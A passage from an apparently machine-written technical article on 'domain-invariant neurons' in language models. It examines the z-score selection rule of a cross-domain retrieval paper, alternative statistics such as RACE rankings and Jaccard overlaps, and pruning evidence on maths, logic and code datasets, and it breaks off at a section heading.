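# Domain-invariant neurons in language models and the pruning evidence for them

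## Neurons, domains and what it means for a unit to be invariant

Domain-invariant neurons are units in a language model that researchers select because they behave alike on different kinds of text, such as maths word problems and formal logic exercises. A unit here is any single number that the model computes between its input and its output. Researchers study such units to learn whether a model that can do arithmetic and follow a syllogism uses some of the same machinery for both. If it does, traces of the sharing should be visible in its internal numbers. The clearest example of this approach is *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, in which Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) select such units in several open models, remove them from one model to see how much worse its predictions become, and use them to choose worked examples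 for prompts.

### Inside one layer

A language model of the usual design, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In every layer two blocks each compute an update and add it to the vector. The attention block gathers information from the current token and those before it, while the feed-forward block, also known as the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. With normalisation left out, a layer does no more than this:

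$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the hidden-state vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the attention block's output and $f^{l}$ is the feed-forward block's output. The hidden state, usually called the residual stream, is thus a running total to which every component so far has contributed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture from this point of view. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

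Three kinds of number in a language model are called neurons: residual dimensions, MLP neurons and attention output channels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the open Meta model on which Yan and colleagues run their pruning test, the hidden-state vector has 4,096 entries, called residual dimensions. The feed-forward block expands this vector to 14,336 intermediate values, the MLP neurons, before compressing it again, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each MLP neuron has an output vector fixed in training, and the neuron's value sets how much of that vector the block adds to the residual stream. In the attention block, 32 heads (parallel sub-blocks) together produce another 4,096 numbers, each of which also scales an output vector. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, call these numbers attention dimensions, and Wang, Liu and colleagues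 (2026), in *RACE*, call them attention neurons, but "attention output channel" is less ambiguous.

| Unit | Number per layer in Llama-3.1-8B | What setting it to zero takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Residual dimension | 4,096 | Everything that all components so far have added to one coordinate |
| MLP neuron | 14,336 | One output vector's share of one feed-forward update |
| Attention output channel | 4,096 | One output vector's share of one attention update |

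The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but uses it for MLP neurons. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the outputs of a non-linear function and call everything else a unit or a dimension. Yan and colleagues use it for residual dimensions, so their neuron $k$ is the $k$-th coordinate of the hidden state. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) does the same, counting 4,096 neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

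Ferrando and colleagues think MLP neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful because the feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to each intermediate value separately. If two matrices were applied in a row without such a function, one could rotate the intermediate vector, build the opposite rotation into the second matrix, and get the same output from different intermediate values. There would then be no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself. The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates. (Normalisation rescales the vector, but its per-coordinate weights can be folded into the next matrix.) So a residual dimension that behaves in an orderly way across two domains needs more explaining than an MLP neuron that does. Each residual dimension is also a sum of contributions from many components, and Knittel and Pfister note that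 this makes it hard to trace where a given value comes from.

### From many tokens to one number

A unit takes a new value at every token, so comparing domains requires reducing each input to one number per unit. Yan and colleagues use the plain average over tokens. Suppose a unit has the values 1, 3, 2 and 2 on a four-token maths problem. Its average for that input is 2. Its average on a second maths problem is 3, so its mean for the maths domain is 2.5. Two logic questions give averages of 0 and 0.5, so its mean for the logic domain is 0.25.

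Whether 2.5 is a lot depends on the unit, because units differ greatly in scale. A z-score puts them on a common footing: it is the distance of a value from a reference mean, counted in standard deviations. If the unit averages 1 over some reference collection of inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then

$$z_{\text{maths}} = \frac{2.5 - 1}{0.5} = 3, \qquad z_{\text{logic}} = \frac{0.25 - 1}{0.5} = -1.5.$$

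The sign of a z-score is the unit's polarity in that domain. This unit's activation is well above its usual level on maths and below it on logic, so its polarities disagree. If its logic mean were 2 instead of 0.25, its z-score for logic would be 2 and the polarities would agree. Yan and colleagues look for this kind of agreement, though their exact rule depends on the choice of reference.

Averaging over tokens is convenient, but it discards where in the text a unit responds. A unit with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 responds only at the last token, yet it has the same average as the unit in the example, which stays near 2 throughout. This loss matters for a claim about reasoning, because a step of reasoning happens at a particular place in the text.

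### Perplexity, pruning and in-context learning

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens has a geometric mean of 1/4 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity can be computed without an answer key and is sensitive to small amounts of damage to the model, so it is useful for testing what a unit contributes. But it counts every token, and most tokens in a word problem are ordinary English rather than steps of the solution.

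Pruning, or ablation, removes a unit's influence by overwriting its value at every token while the rest of the model runs as usual. The simplest replacement is zero. Knittel and Pfister use the unit's average value, and others use its value on a different input. These interventions differ greatly when the unit's usual value is far from zero. Since removing any unit may do some harm, the useful measure is how much the harm exceeds a random baseline, which is the harm from removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layer.

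In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The user writes a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues in the same manner. The solved problems usually come from the same domain as the new one. Yan and colleagues study the case where no solved examples are available for the target domain, the one with the questions to answer, so the prompt takes two from a source domain instead.

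### The three datasets

A domain, in this line of work, is whatever a dataset contains. Yan and colleagues use one dataset for mathematics and two for logic.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level maths word problems commissioned from human writers. Each solution takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. Four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

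*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) contains logic puzzles in natural English. Computer science students and researchers wrote sets of premises and conclusions, where each conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises. They also translated every sentence into first-order logic (the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not") so that a program could check the labels. In one item, the premises list six types of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out five of the types for him. It follows that Tom is the remaining type, an Ocellated wild turkey. The conclusion "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown because no premise mentions Joey.

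Reports of FOLIO's size differ. Its creators count 1,430 conclusions on 487 sets of premises, and *FOL2NS* (2026), which builds on the dataset, gives 1,001 training and 203 validation items. Yan and colleagues list 5,216 training and 500 test items for FOLIO and do not explain the difference. They may have used an expanded version. Until that is clear, their FOLIO scores are hard to compare with others.

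PrOntoQA is a synthetic dataset from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022). Its questions come from a program that invents a small hierarchy of concepts, moves up the hierarchy to produce a proof, and turns the result into simple sentences. An item might state that each cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that Fae is a cat, with some irrelevant facts about mammals and vertebrates mixed in, and then ask whether it is true or false that Fae is not herbivorous. The correct answer is "true". Every question can be answered by repeatedly applying one rule, modus ponens, which concludes "x is a B" from "all A are B" and "x is an A". The program can also generate items about fictional concepts, which Saparov and He wanted because a model cannot answer those from memory.

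The maths and logic sets differ in more than their reasoning. GSM8K contains many digits and has numerical answers, while the logic sets consist largely of general statements about categories and have labels as answers. But all three are made up of short English texts that give some facts and then pose a problem. A unit could respond similarly across them because of either the reasoning or the format.

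### Where the idea comes from

The word "invariant" comes from domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. A typical case is a classifier of film reviews applied to unlabelled book reviews. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train a network with two outputs, one that predicts a review's label and one that predicts its domain. Training adjusts the features shared by both outputs so that the label predictions are accurate and the domain predictions are poor. If this succeeds, the features carry information about the label and have the same or nearly the same distribution in both domains. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) pursue the same goal in image recognition by adding a penalty to the training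 objective that grows with the distance between the source and target distributions. They apply it to the top three layers of the network, where features tend to be most specific to the original task.

Both methods rest on a theorem by Ben-David and co-workers. It bounds a classifier's error on the target domain by the sum of its error on the source domain, a distance between the two domains, the lowest combined error that a single classifier could achieve on both domains, and terms that shrink as the amount of data grows. One can estimate the distance by training a second classifier to tell the domains apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimate is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. Making features invariant reduces this distance but does not by itself control the lowest combined error, so invariant features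 can still fail to transfer.

Yan and colleagues cite both papers as forerunners, but they search an already trained language model for coordinates that are invariant, without training it further. Their standard is also looser. Ganin and colleagues want features that, taken together, don't allow a classifier to identify the domain, while Yan and colleagues compare the mean of one coordinate at a time across domains. Correct prediction is half of the objective in domain adaptation, but Yan and colleagues select units without labels, so their selection doesn't depend on whether a unit helps the model answer correctly.

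### Three claims about a shared unit

Calling a unit invariant across maths and logic may mean only that its activation looks similar in the two domains. Measuring activations is enough to test this claim, but the similarity may have a mundane explanation, such as the unit responding to full stops or to English.

A different claim is that the model needs the unit in both domains, so removing it makes the model worse at each. Average activations cannot establish this, because later layers may make little use of the unit's activation, however consistent it is. The evidence has to come from pruning the unit and comparing the effect with that of pruning randomly chosen units.

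Shared computation is the further claim that the unit does the same job in both domains. Even a successful pruning test can't establish this. Many components write to a residual dimension and many later ones read from it, so the same dimension might help to hold an intermediate sum during a GSM8K problem and a negation during a FOLIO puzzle. Pruning it would then hurt performance on both, even if the dimension were all they shared. Showing that the job is shared would require finding out what the unit carries, for instance by taking its value from a maths problem, inserting it into a logic problem, and checking whether the answer changes as the supposed job predicts.

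A unit can also perform the same computation in two domains without having the same average activation in both. Imagine a unit that responds once at the end of each reasoning step, in both maths and logic. Those moments make up a large fraction of the tokens in a terse word problem, but a small fraction in a puzzle with a long list of premises. The unit's token averages would differ between the domains, so a search for matching averages could miss it, even though it is the kind of unit the search was meant to find.

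Yan and colleagues make all three kinds of claim. They select units for consistent polarity, infer from pruning that the units are functionally important for reasoning across domains, and hold that the examples retrieved using these units share a reasoning structure with the question. In their limitations section, however, they describe the causal role of the neurons as preliminary.

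## Selecting neurons by cross-domain z-scores

A unit's polarity depends on which mean serves as the reference. Because Yan and colleagues take the reference mean from the two domains they are comparing, their rule selects no units when applied exactly as printed. They still report results for selected units, so they must have used a different version of the rule. The plausible versions select very different parts of the model.

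### The rule as printed

Take one layer of the model, and let $h_{k,t}(x)$ be the value of residual dimension $k$ at token $t$ of input $x$. The first step averages this value over the input's $|x|$ tokens:

$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} h_{k,t}(x)$$

The source mean $m_k^S$ is the average of $a_k(x)$ over the $n_S$ source inputs, and the target mean $m_k^T$ is its average over the $n_T$ target inputs.

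Next, Yan and colleagues pool the source and target inputs and compute the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of $a_k(x)$ over the whole pool. Each domain then gets one z-score:

$$z_k^S = \frac{m_k^S - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad z_k^T = \frac{m_k^T - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A unit counts as domain-invariant if both scores lie above a threshold $\tau$ or both lie below its negative:

$$\left(z_k^S > \tau \ \text{and}\ z_k^T > \tau\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \left(z_k^S < -\tau \ \text{and}\ z_k^T < -\tau\right)$$

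The threshold excludes units that stay near their usual level, but a unit's two scores can still differ greatly in size. With a threshold of 0.5, a unit with scores of 0.6 and 5 would qualify. If more than $K$ units qualify, the rule keeps the $K$ with the largest summed magnitude, $|z_k^S| + |z_k^T|$.

Yan and colleagues do not report a value for $\tau$, although their limitations section mentions "fixed thresholds". They set $K$ through a selection ratio, varied from 0.03 to 0.1. If the ratio is a share of the 4,096 residual dimensions in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they keep between 123 and 410 units per layer.

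To choose among settings, they measured how accurately a model answered when its prompt contained examples retrieved with the selected units. This choice therefore uses labels, although the selection rule itself does not. Higher ratios gave slightly better accuracy on average, with a large variance, and later layers did consistently better than earlier ones. The highest accuracy, 0.659, came from the lowest ratio, 0.03, in layers L-4:-1, roughly the last four. That ratio did worst on average, so the ratio probably matters less than the choice of layers.

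Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of late layers to their more "task-specific and transferable" representations. These two properties are in tension. Long and colleagues penalised the top layers of their image networks because task-specific features transfer badly. Late layers may well be the best place to look for useful units in a language model, but the accuracy figures don't show that the units there are more invariant.

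### Why no unit can pass

The problem follows from the printed definitions alone. Let $w = n_S/(n_S+n_T)$ be the share of source inputs in the pool. The pooled mean is then a weighted average of the two domain means:

$$\mu_k = w\,m_k^S + (1-w)\,m_k^T$$

Substituting this into the two z-scores gives

$$z_k^S = \frac{(1-w)\,(m_k^S - m_k^T)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad z_k^T = -\frac{w\,(m_k^S - m_k^T)}{\sigma_k}.$$

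Both $w$ and $1-w$ are positive, so the scores have opposite signs whenever the domain means differ. If the means are equal, both scores are zero. So for any threshold $\tau \geq 0$, no unit can have both scores above $\tau$ or both below $-\tau$.

Consider a unit that behaves much as the method's name suggests it should. Its mean is 2.0 on maths and 1.8 on logic, the two pools are equally large, and its standard deviation within each domain is 0.5. The pooled mean is 1.9. The pooled variance is the within-domain variance plus a term for the gap between the domains:

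$$\sigma_k^2 = 0.5^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(2.0-1.8)^2 = 0.26$$

So $\sigma_k$ is about 0.510, and the z-scores are

$$z_k^{\text{maths}} = \frac{2.0-1.9}{0.510} = +0.196, \qquad z_k^{\text{logic}} = \frac{1.8-1.9}{0.510} = -0.196.$$

The unit is nearly as active on logic as on maths, but its z-scores for the two domains have opposite signs, so it fails the selection test. If its mean activation on logic were 1.99, the scores would be closer to zero but would still have opposite signs.

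Pools of unequal size change the scores but not this result. With three logic inputs for every maths input, the pooled mean moves to 1.85, and the scores become about +0.30 for maths and −0.10 for logic. The actual proportions are uncertain because the published training set sizes differ. The DIN (domain-invariant neuron) paper lists 7,473 training items for GSM8K and 5,216 for FOLIO, while *CoDA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, lists 7,037 and 1,004. If the pools are the full training sets, maths makes up 59 per cent of the pool by the first paper's figures and 88 per cent by the second's, and no unit passes in either case.

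The same algebra limits how large the scores can be. The general form of the pooled variance is

$$\sigma_k^2 = s_k^2 + w(1-w)(m_k^S - m_k^T)^2,$$

where $s_k^2$ is the variance within the domains. Even if the unit never varied within a domain, so that $s_k$ were zero, the source score could not exceed $\sqrt{(1-w)/w}$ in magnitude, and the target score could not exceed the inverse of that number. With equal pools, both limits are 1. With the DIN paper's 7,473 GSM8K items and 22,000 PrOntoQA items, the limits are about 1.72 for maths and 0.58 for logic. Scores of 2 or 3 in the output of the authors' program would thus be enough to show that it computes something else.

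### What the ranking picks out

The tie-break has a separate problem. Because the two scores have opposite signs, adding their magnitudes recovers the whole gap between the domain means:

$$|z_k^S| + |z_k^T| = \frac{(1-w)\,|m_k^S-m_k^T| + w\,|m_k^S-m_k^T|}{\sigma_k} = \frac{|m_k^S - m_k^T|}{\sigma_k}$$

The pool sizes cancel out. Ranking units by this sum puts those that differ most between the domains at the top. The unit with means of 2.0 and 1.8 has a sum of 0.39. A second unit, with means of 2.0 on maths and 0.5 on logic and the same spread within each domain, has scores of about +0.83 and −0.83. Their absolute values sum to 1.66, so this unit would rank well above the first.

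A program that skips the threshold, or falls back on the ranking when no unit passes, would still return $K$ units, and nothing in the output would look wrong. But those units would be the best ones for telling the domains apart. If the second unit's averages follow a normal distribution in each domain, a cut-off at 1.25, halfway between its means, would identify an input's domain correctly about 93 per cent of the time. The same method with the first unit would be right 58 per cent of the time. On the 0-to-2 distance scale from domain adaptation, the second unit alone gives 1.73 and the first gives 0.32. Ganin and colleagues train their networks to remove features like the second unit.

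### Which rule produced the results

Yan and colleagues report that removing their selected units substantially degrades the model, so the selected set cannot have been empty. The selection ratio can affect accuracy only if more units qualify than the rule keeps. If the small differences they found between ratios are real, more than 3 per cent of the dimensions must have qualified.

The text of the paper does not determine which neurons were selected, but the paper links to a public code repository, and the statistic computed there would settle it. *CoDA*, a later paper, uses the method as a baseline but does not help much, because its table summarises the method as "Universal-neurons-based Retrieval", which fits almost any version of the rule.

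Several changes to the definition would let some units pass. Each compares a unit with something different and would give "invariant" a different meaning.

### Testing for a small gap

The most direct change is to drop the pooled mean and ask whether the two domain means are close together. A unit would pass if

$$\frac{|m_k^S - m_k^T|}{s_k} < \delta$$

for some margin $\delta$, where $s_k$ is again the unit's standard deviation within a domain. The unit with means of 2.0 and 1.8 has a ratio of 0.4, so it passes with a margin of 0.5 and fails with one of 0.25. The unit with means of 2.0 and 0.5 has a ratio of 3 and fails both.

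The researcher has to choose the size of the margin in advance. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because its result depends on the amount of data. With 500 inputs from each domain, the standard error of the gap for the first unit is about 0.03. A gap of 0.2 is more than six times that, so the difference would be clearly significant even though the means are almost the same. With ten inputs from each domain, the difference would usually not be significant, and the unit would seem invariant.

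The printed inequalities become a small-gap test if the threshold is negative and the pools are equal. With $\tau = -0.5$, both conditions require the two scores to have magnitudes below 0.5. Yan and colleagues do not describe such a test, and their ranking would still favour the largest gaps among the units that passed. A small-gap rule would have to reverse that ranking.

A small-gap test matches the name "domain-invariant" better than any other version, but it would select many uninteresting units. Any unit that stays near a constant value on all text, whether 0 or 12, would pass. To exclude these, the rule would need a further condition, for instance that the unit varies between problems within each domain. Even then, a unit that tracks sentence length would qualify if the two datasets had sentences of similar length.

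Equal means can also hide different behaviour. Imagine a unit that averages 0 on half of the maths problems and 4 on the other half, but 2 on every logic problem. Its means are identical, although it separates two kinds of maths problem and treats all logic problems alike. Detecting this requires comparing whole distributions. In *CoDA*, Yan and colleagues do so with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. For a single unit with averages $s_1, \ldots, s_{n_S}$ on the source inputs and $t_1, \ldots, t_{n_T}$ on the target inputs, it is

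$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n_S^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{n_T^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{n_S n_T}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(s_i,t_j).$$

The kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two values are. The first two terms compare inputs within each domain, and the third compares inputs across domains. If $\kappa$ is the product of the two values, the expression reduces to $(m_k^S - m_k^T)^2$, the squared gap between the means. A kernel that decreases with the distance between the values is also sensitive to the distributions' shapes. With $\kappa(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the unit just described has a squared discrepancy of about 1.23, whereas two identical distributions would give 0.

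*CoDA* applies this distance to whole hidden-state vectors, as a penalty while training a small added network that shifts the hidden states of both domains. It does not use the distance to select units. The same formula could select units if it were applied to one coordinate at a time, and it would come closer than a comparison of means to what Ganin and colleagues called invariance. It would still admit idle units, because a unit that is always zero has the same distribution in every domain.

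### Measuring from a different reference

Another option is to keep the printed inequalities and take the mean and standard deviation from a separate collection of text, as in the earlier example with z-scores of 3 and −1.5. The two scores then no longer have to have opposite signs. If the unit with means of 2.0 and 1.8 averages 1.0 on the reference text with a standard deviation of 0.5, its scores are 2.0 and 1.6, and it passes at any threshold below 1.6. With the same behaviour on maths and logic, a reference mean of 3.0 would make both scores negative, and one of 1.9 would give them opposite signs again.

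This version selects units that shift in the same direction when the text changes from the reference to a problem from either domain. If the reference is encyclopedia articles, a unit could pass by responding to something other than reasoning, because maths and logic problems are also shorter, contain more invented people and usually end in a question. A better reference would be short texts in the same format whose question only asks for a fact already stated, since a shared shift away from those texts would be harder to attribute to the format.

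The ranking would still be weak, because adding the two magnitudes favours units that score high in one domain and low in the other. A unit with scores of 5 and 0.6 totals 5.6 and ranks above a unit with 2.5 in both domains, which totals 5. Ranking by the smaller magnitude would put the second unit first, which better suits a search for shared behaviour.

Yan and colleagues list only GSM8K, FOLIO and PrOntoQA as their data, with no general text. They could have computed one mean and standard deviation over all three datasets and then compared the datasets in pairs. The z-scores of the domains in a pool, weighted by domain size, always add up to zero. Three domains can therefore never all agree in sign, and two can agree only if the third lies on the other side of the mean.

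Suppose a unit has means of 2.0 on GSM8K, 1.8 on FOLIO and 0.4 on PrOntoQA, with equally large datasets and a within-domain deviation of 0.5. The pooled mean is 1.4 and the pooled deviation about 0.87, so the z-scores are roughly +0.69, +0.46 and −1.15. With a threshold of 0.4, the unit counts as invariant between maths and FOLIO, but only because PrOntoQA, the other logic dataset, has a much lower mean. Such a unit might respond to the natural wording of the first two datasets, which PrOntoQA's generated sentences lack.

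A simpler reference is zero. "Polarity" would then mean the sign of the activation, and a unit would pass if its mean were clearly positive in both domains or clearly negative in both. *Bag of Dims*, a paper on Amazon's research site, offers some support for treating raw signs as meaningful. It models the hidden state as independent binary registers, with each dimension encoding content through its sign. In a test with 200 prompts, individual dimensions behaved consistently across prompts from the same domain and were nearly independent of one another, with less than 0.006 bits of mutual information between dimensions.

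Consistency within a domain is different from agreement between domains, though. If each dimension's sign were an independent coin toss in each domain, about 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B would have the same sign in two domains by chance. Many more would agree if dimensions have fixed offsets that barely depend on the input. The unit with means of 2.0 and 1.8 is almost four standard deviations above zero in maths and about three and a half above it in logic, but it might be just as far above zero on a recipe. Zero is a convenient reference, but using it does not exclude units that are active regardless of the input.

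Matching signs could even come from a small inconsistency in the averaging. If a program computes the pooled mean over all tokens but each domain mean over inputs, long inputs count for more in the pooled mean than in the domain means. Suppose each domain has one 10-token input with an average of 3 and one 90-token input with an average of 1. Both domain means are 2, but the pooled mean is 1.2, so both scores are positive. The units that pass are those whose averages rise or fall with the length of the text. For example, a unit with one huge value at the first token would pass, because its average shrinks as the text gets longer.

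### Comparing a unit with the rest of its layer

The remaining possibility is to standardise across the dimensions of a layer. For each domain separately, take the vector of all $d$ domain means in the layer, and measure how far each entry lies from the average entry:

$$z_k^S = \frac{m_k^S - \bar m^S}{\mathrm{sd}(m_1^S,\ldots,m_d^S)}, \qquad \bar m^S = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j^S$$

and likewise for the target domain. In code, the difference from standardising over inputs can be as small as which axis of a table the program averages along. Each domain now has its own reference, so the signs can agree. The question has changed, however. The score no longer measures whether a unit is unusually active for that unit. It measures whether the unit is large compared with its neighbours.

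Take a layer with 1,000 dimensions. In both domains, 999 of them have means scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the last one has a mean of 12. The average over the layer is 0.012, and the standard deviation over the layer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{999\cdot 0.3^2 + 12^2}{1000} - 0.012^2} \approx 0.483.$$

The large dimension's score is $(12 - 0.012)/0.483$, or about 25, in each domain. That passes any reasonable threshold, and the dimension ranks first with a summed magnitude of about 50.

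It also lowers the scores of all the others, because it alone raises the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.483. A dimension with a mean of 0.3 in both domains scores 0.6 instead of 1. If the ordinary means follow a normal distribution, only about one of the 999 would score above 2 or below −2 in a given domain. The highest selection ratio would require a tenth of the layer to qualify, so the threshold would have to fall to about 1. The ranking would then keep the dimensions in order of size, starting with the one whose mean is 12.

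Size in this sense is a poor guide to whether a unit has anything to do with reasoning. The unit at 12 might have the same value on every text. A unit that rises from 0.1 on ordinary prose to 0.3 on both maths and logic problems could be far more informative, but its score is only about 0.6 in each domain. This reading would also change how to interpret the pruning result, because real models contain dimensions that are always very large, and removing them can severely damage the model.

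Standardising across the layer is the most likely explanation for the reported sets, judging from the text alone. It requires no extra data, makes the threshold and the ranking work together as described, and assumes only a small mismatch between the formula and the code. A separate reference corpus would fit the inequalities equally well, but the paper lists none. A small-gap test would require different inequalities and the opposite ranking.

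Anyone with the paper's code could test part of this without reading the code closely, by comparing the units it selects for GSM8K and FOLIO with those it selects for GSM8K and PrOntoQA. If the reference is a pool of all three datasets, the two sets cannot share a unit, because when GSM8K and FOLIO fall on the same side of a unit's mean, PrOntoQA must fall on the other. If the code standardises across the layer instead, the two sets would be very similar, provided that the same dimensions are large on all kinds of text. It should then also select much the same units for two datasets that involve no reasoning, such as recipes and weather reports.

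## Other statistics for finding units shared between domains

Researchers can also find shared units without a reference mean. They can rank a layer's units separately in each domain and keep those near the top of every list, measure how much a unit's behaviour reveals about the domain, or count how often a unit is active in each domain. Work on programming, translation and multilingual text has used all of these statistics. Any of them could replace the z-score rule for maths and logic, but they select different units because each defines sharing differently.

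### Ranking units in each domain and intersecting the lists

RACE (Residual Alignment for Consistency Estimation) is a detailed example of a ranking method. Wang and colleagues designed it for MLP neurons and attention output channels. If unit $j$ has the value $v_j$ and the output vector $o_j$, the block's update at one token is $u = \sum_j v_j o_j$. RACE measures how much each contribution adds in the direction of the total:

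$$e_j = v_j\, o_j \cdot \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

Suppose a block has three units, whose contributions in two dimensions are (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2). They add up to (4, 0), so their projections onto that update are 3, 1 and 0, which sum to its length. The third unit is active but scores zero because its contribution cancels part of the second unit's. The projection does not show whether later layers use the update. Wang and colleagues accept this limit because later layers often transform or erase what earlier ones write, so comparing a middle layer's update directly with the final answer is misleading.

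On maths and code, RACE records a projection at every token that the model generates while solving problems. With the open model Qwen3-4B, the 378 Python tasks of a dataset called MBPP+ gave 98,560 values per unit, and the 500 maths problems of MATH-500 gave 705,426. RACE then estimates the unit's mean contribution and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar e_j - t\,s_j\right)$$

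Here $\bar e_j$ is the average of the $n$ values, and the factor $n/(n+1)$ comes from a weak prior that acts like one extra observation of zero. For large $n$, $t$ is about 1.645 and the uncertainty $s_j$ is close to $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the values. The score is a lower bound that the true mean exceeds with 95 per cent probability if the method's assumptions hold.

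The penalty is meant to demote units whose average comes from a few outliers, but it has little effect with this many observations. On MBPP+ it is about 0.5 per cent of a standard deviation. A unit that contributes 30 on 1 per cent of tokens and nothing elsewhere has a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of about 2.98 and a score of about 0.284. It ranks above a unit that contributes about 0.28 at every token, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a score of 0.279. The calculation also counts neighbouring tokens in one solution as independent observations. If the first unit's contributions of 30 filled four of the 378 tasks, and each task counted as one observation, its score would fall to about 0.06.

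Rankings by the lower bound and by the plain mean should therefore be nearly the same. On Qwen3-4B, the two had similar effects. Zeroing the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons for code, after excluding those that also rank high on general text, cut MBPP+ accuracy from 82.3 per cent to 3.2 per cent with the bound and 5.8 per cent with the mean. On the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, the same procedure for maths left MATH-500 accuracy at 56.8 per cent with the bound and 74.0 per cent with the mean. The bound's small penalty does not readily explain this 17.2-point gap.

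### How much the lists overlap

RACE scores tend to grow with depth, so Wang and colleagues rank units within each layer. They made one list for MATH-500, one for MBPP+ and one for WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that the model reads instead of generating. They then computed the Jaccard overlap of the three lists, which is the number of units on all three divided by the number on at least one:

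$$J = \frac{|M \cap C \cap G|}{|M \cup C \cup G|}$$

The table gives their averages over layers and the overlap that independent random lists would have. The model is not named in the overlap analysis.

| Share of each layer kept | Attention output channels | MLP neurons | Expected for random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.0037 |

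Wang and colleagues interpret 0.264 as meaning that about 26 per cent of the selected attention channels are common to all three domains. This is a percentage of all the channels on the three lists combined, counting each channel once, so the common channels make up a larger share of any one list. If each list has 100 channels, between 35 and 52 of them are on all three lists, depending on how many others are on exactly two. For MLP neurons, the range is 12 to 22.

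The random figures follow from the size of the lists. If each list independently includes a share $p$ of the layer, a unit is on all three with probability $p^3$ and on at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. For lists of 1 per cent,

$$\frac{0.01^3}{1 - 0.99^3} = \frac{0.000001}{0.029701} \approx 0.00003.$$

A layer of Qwen3-4B has 9,728 MLP neurons, so three random lists, each containing 1 per cent of them, would have about 0.01 neurons in common on average. The observed overlaps are thousands of times larger.

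The chance baseline assumes that a unit's rank on one kind of text is unrelated to its rank on another. A few units with large contributions on all text would be enough to break that assumption, so an overlap this far above chance is less surprising than it sounds. Texts without any problem-solving, such as recipes, would again provide a stricter baseline.

Wang and colleagues' pruning results suggest that most of the top units in each list are general-purpose. When they zeroed the five highest-ranked MLP neurons for code in each layer of Qwen3-4B, perplexity rose by 264 per cent on MBPP+ and by 741 per cent on WikiText-2. To isolate neurons for code, they had to skip every neuron that also ranked high on WikiText-2. Zeroing the top 1 per cent of the remaining neurons raised perplexity by 77 per cent on MBPP+ and by only 3 per cent on WikiText-2.

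The filtered lists are more useful for studying shared reasoning. Pruning the same code neurons raised perplexity on MATH-500 by 24 per cent, and pruning neurons selected for maths in the same way raised it by 129 per cent on MATH-500 and 25 per cent on MBPP+. So maths and code seem to rely on some of the same units beyond those that general text needs. These units might carry steps of reasoning, or they might handle digits, brackets and other symbols common in both. Neurons on both the maths and code lists but not the general list would be a better starting point for finding out than the overlap of all three.

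The difference between attention and MLP units may also be partly noise. When units were ranked on 50 of the MBPP+ tasks instead of all 378, the top 1 per cent of attention channels had a Jaccard overlap of 0.86 with the list from the full set, compared with 0.71 for MLP neurons. Less repeatable lists overlap less across domains even if the underlying units are equally general. The 1 per cent cut-off adds to the problem, because a unit just inside it in two domains and just outside it in the third counts as unshared.

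Intersections can still find units that matter. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of switching off neurons found for one language and neurons chosen for overlap between languages. In one model, switching off the overlapping neurons had an effect score of −14.2 on Mandarin speech, compared with −6.0 for the neurons found on Mandarin alone (more negative means more damage). However, the task in that study is the same in every language, whereas it is unclear whether maths and logic share a task.

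### Mutual information with the domain

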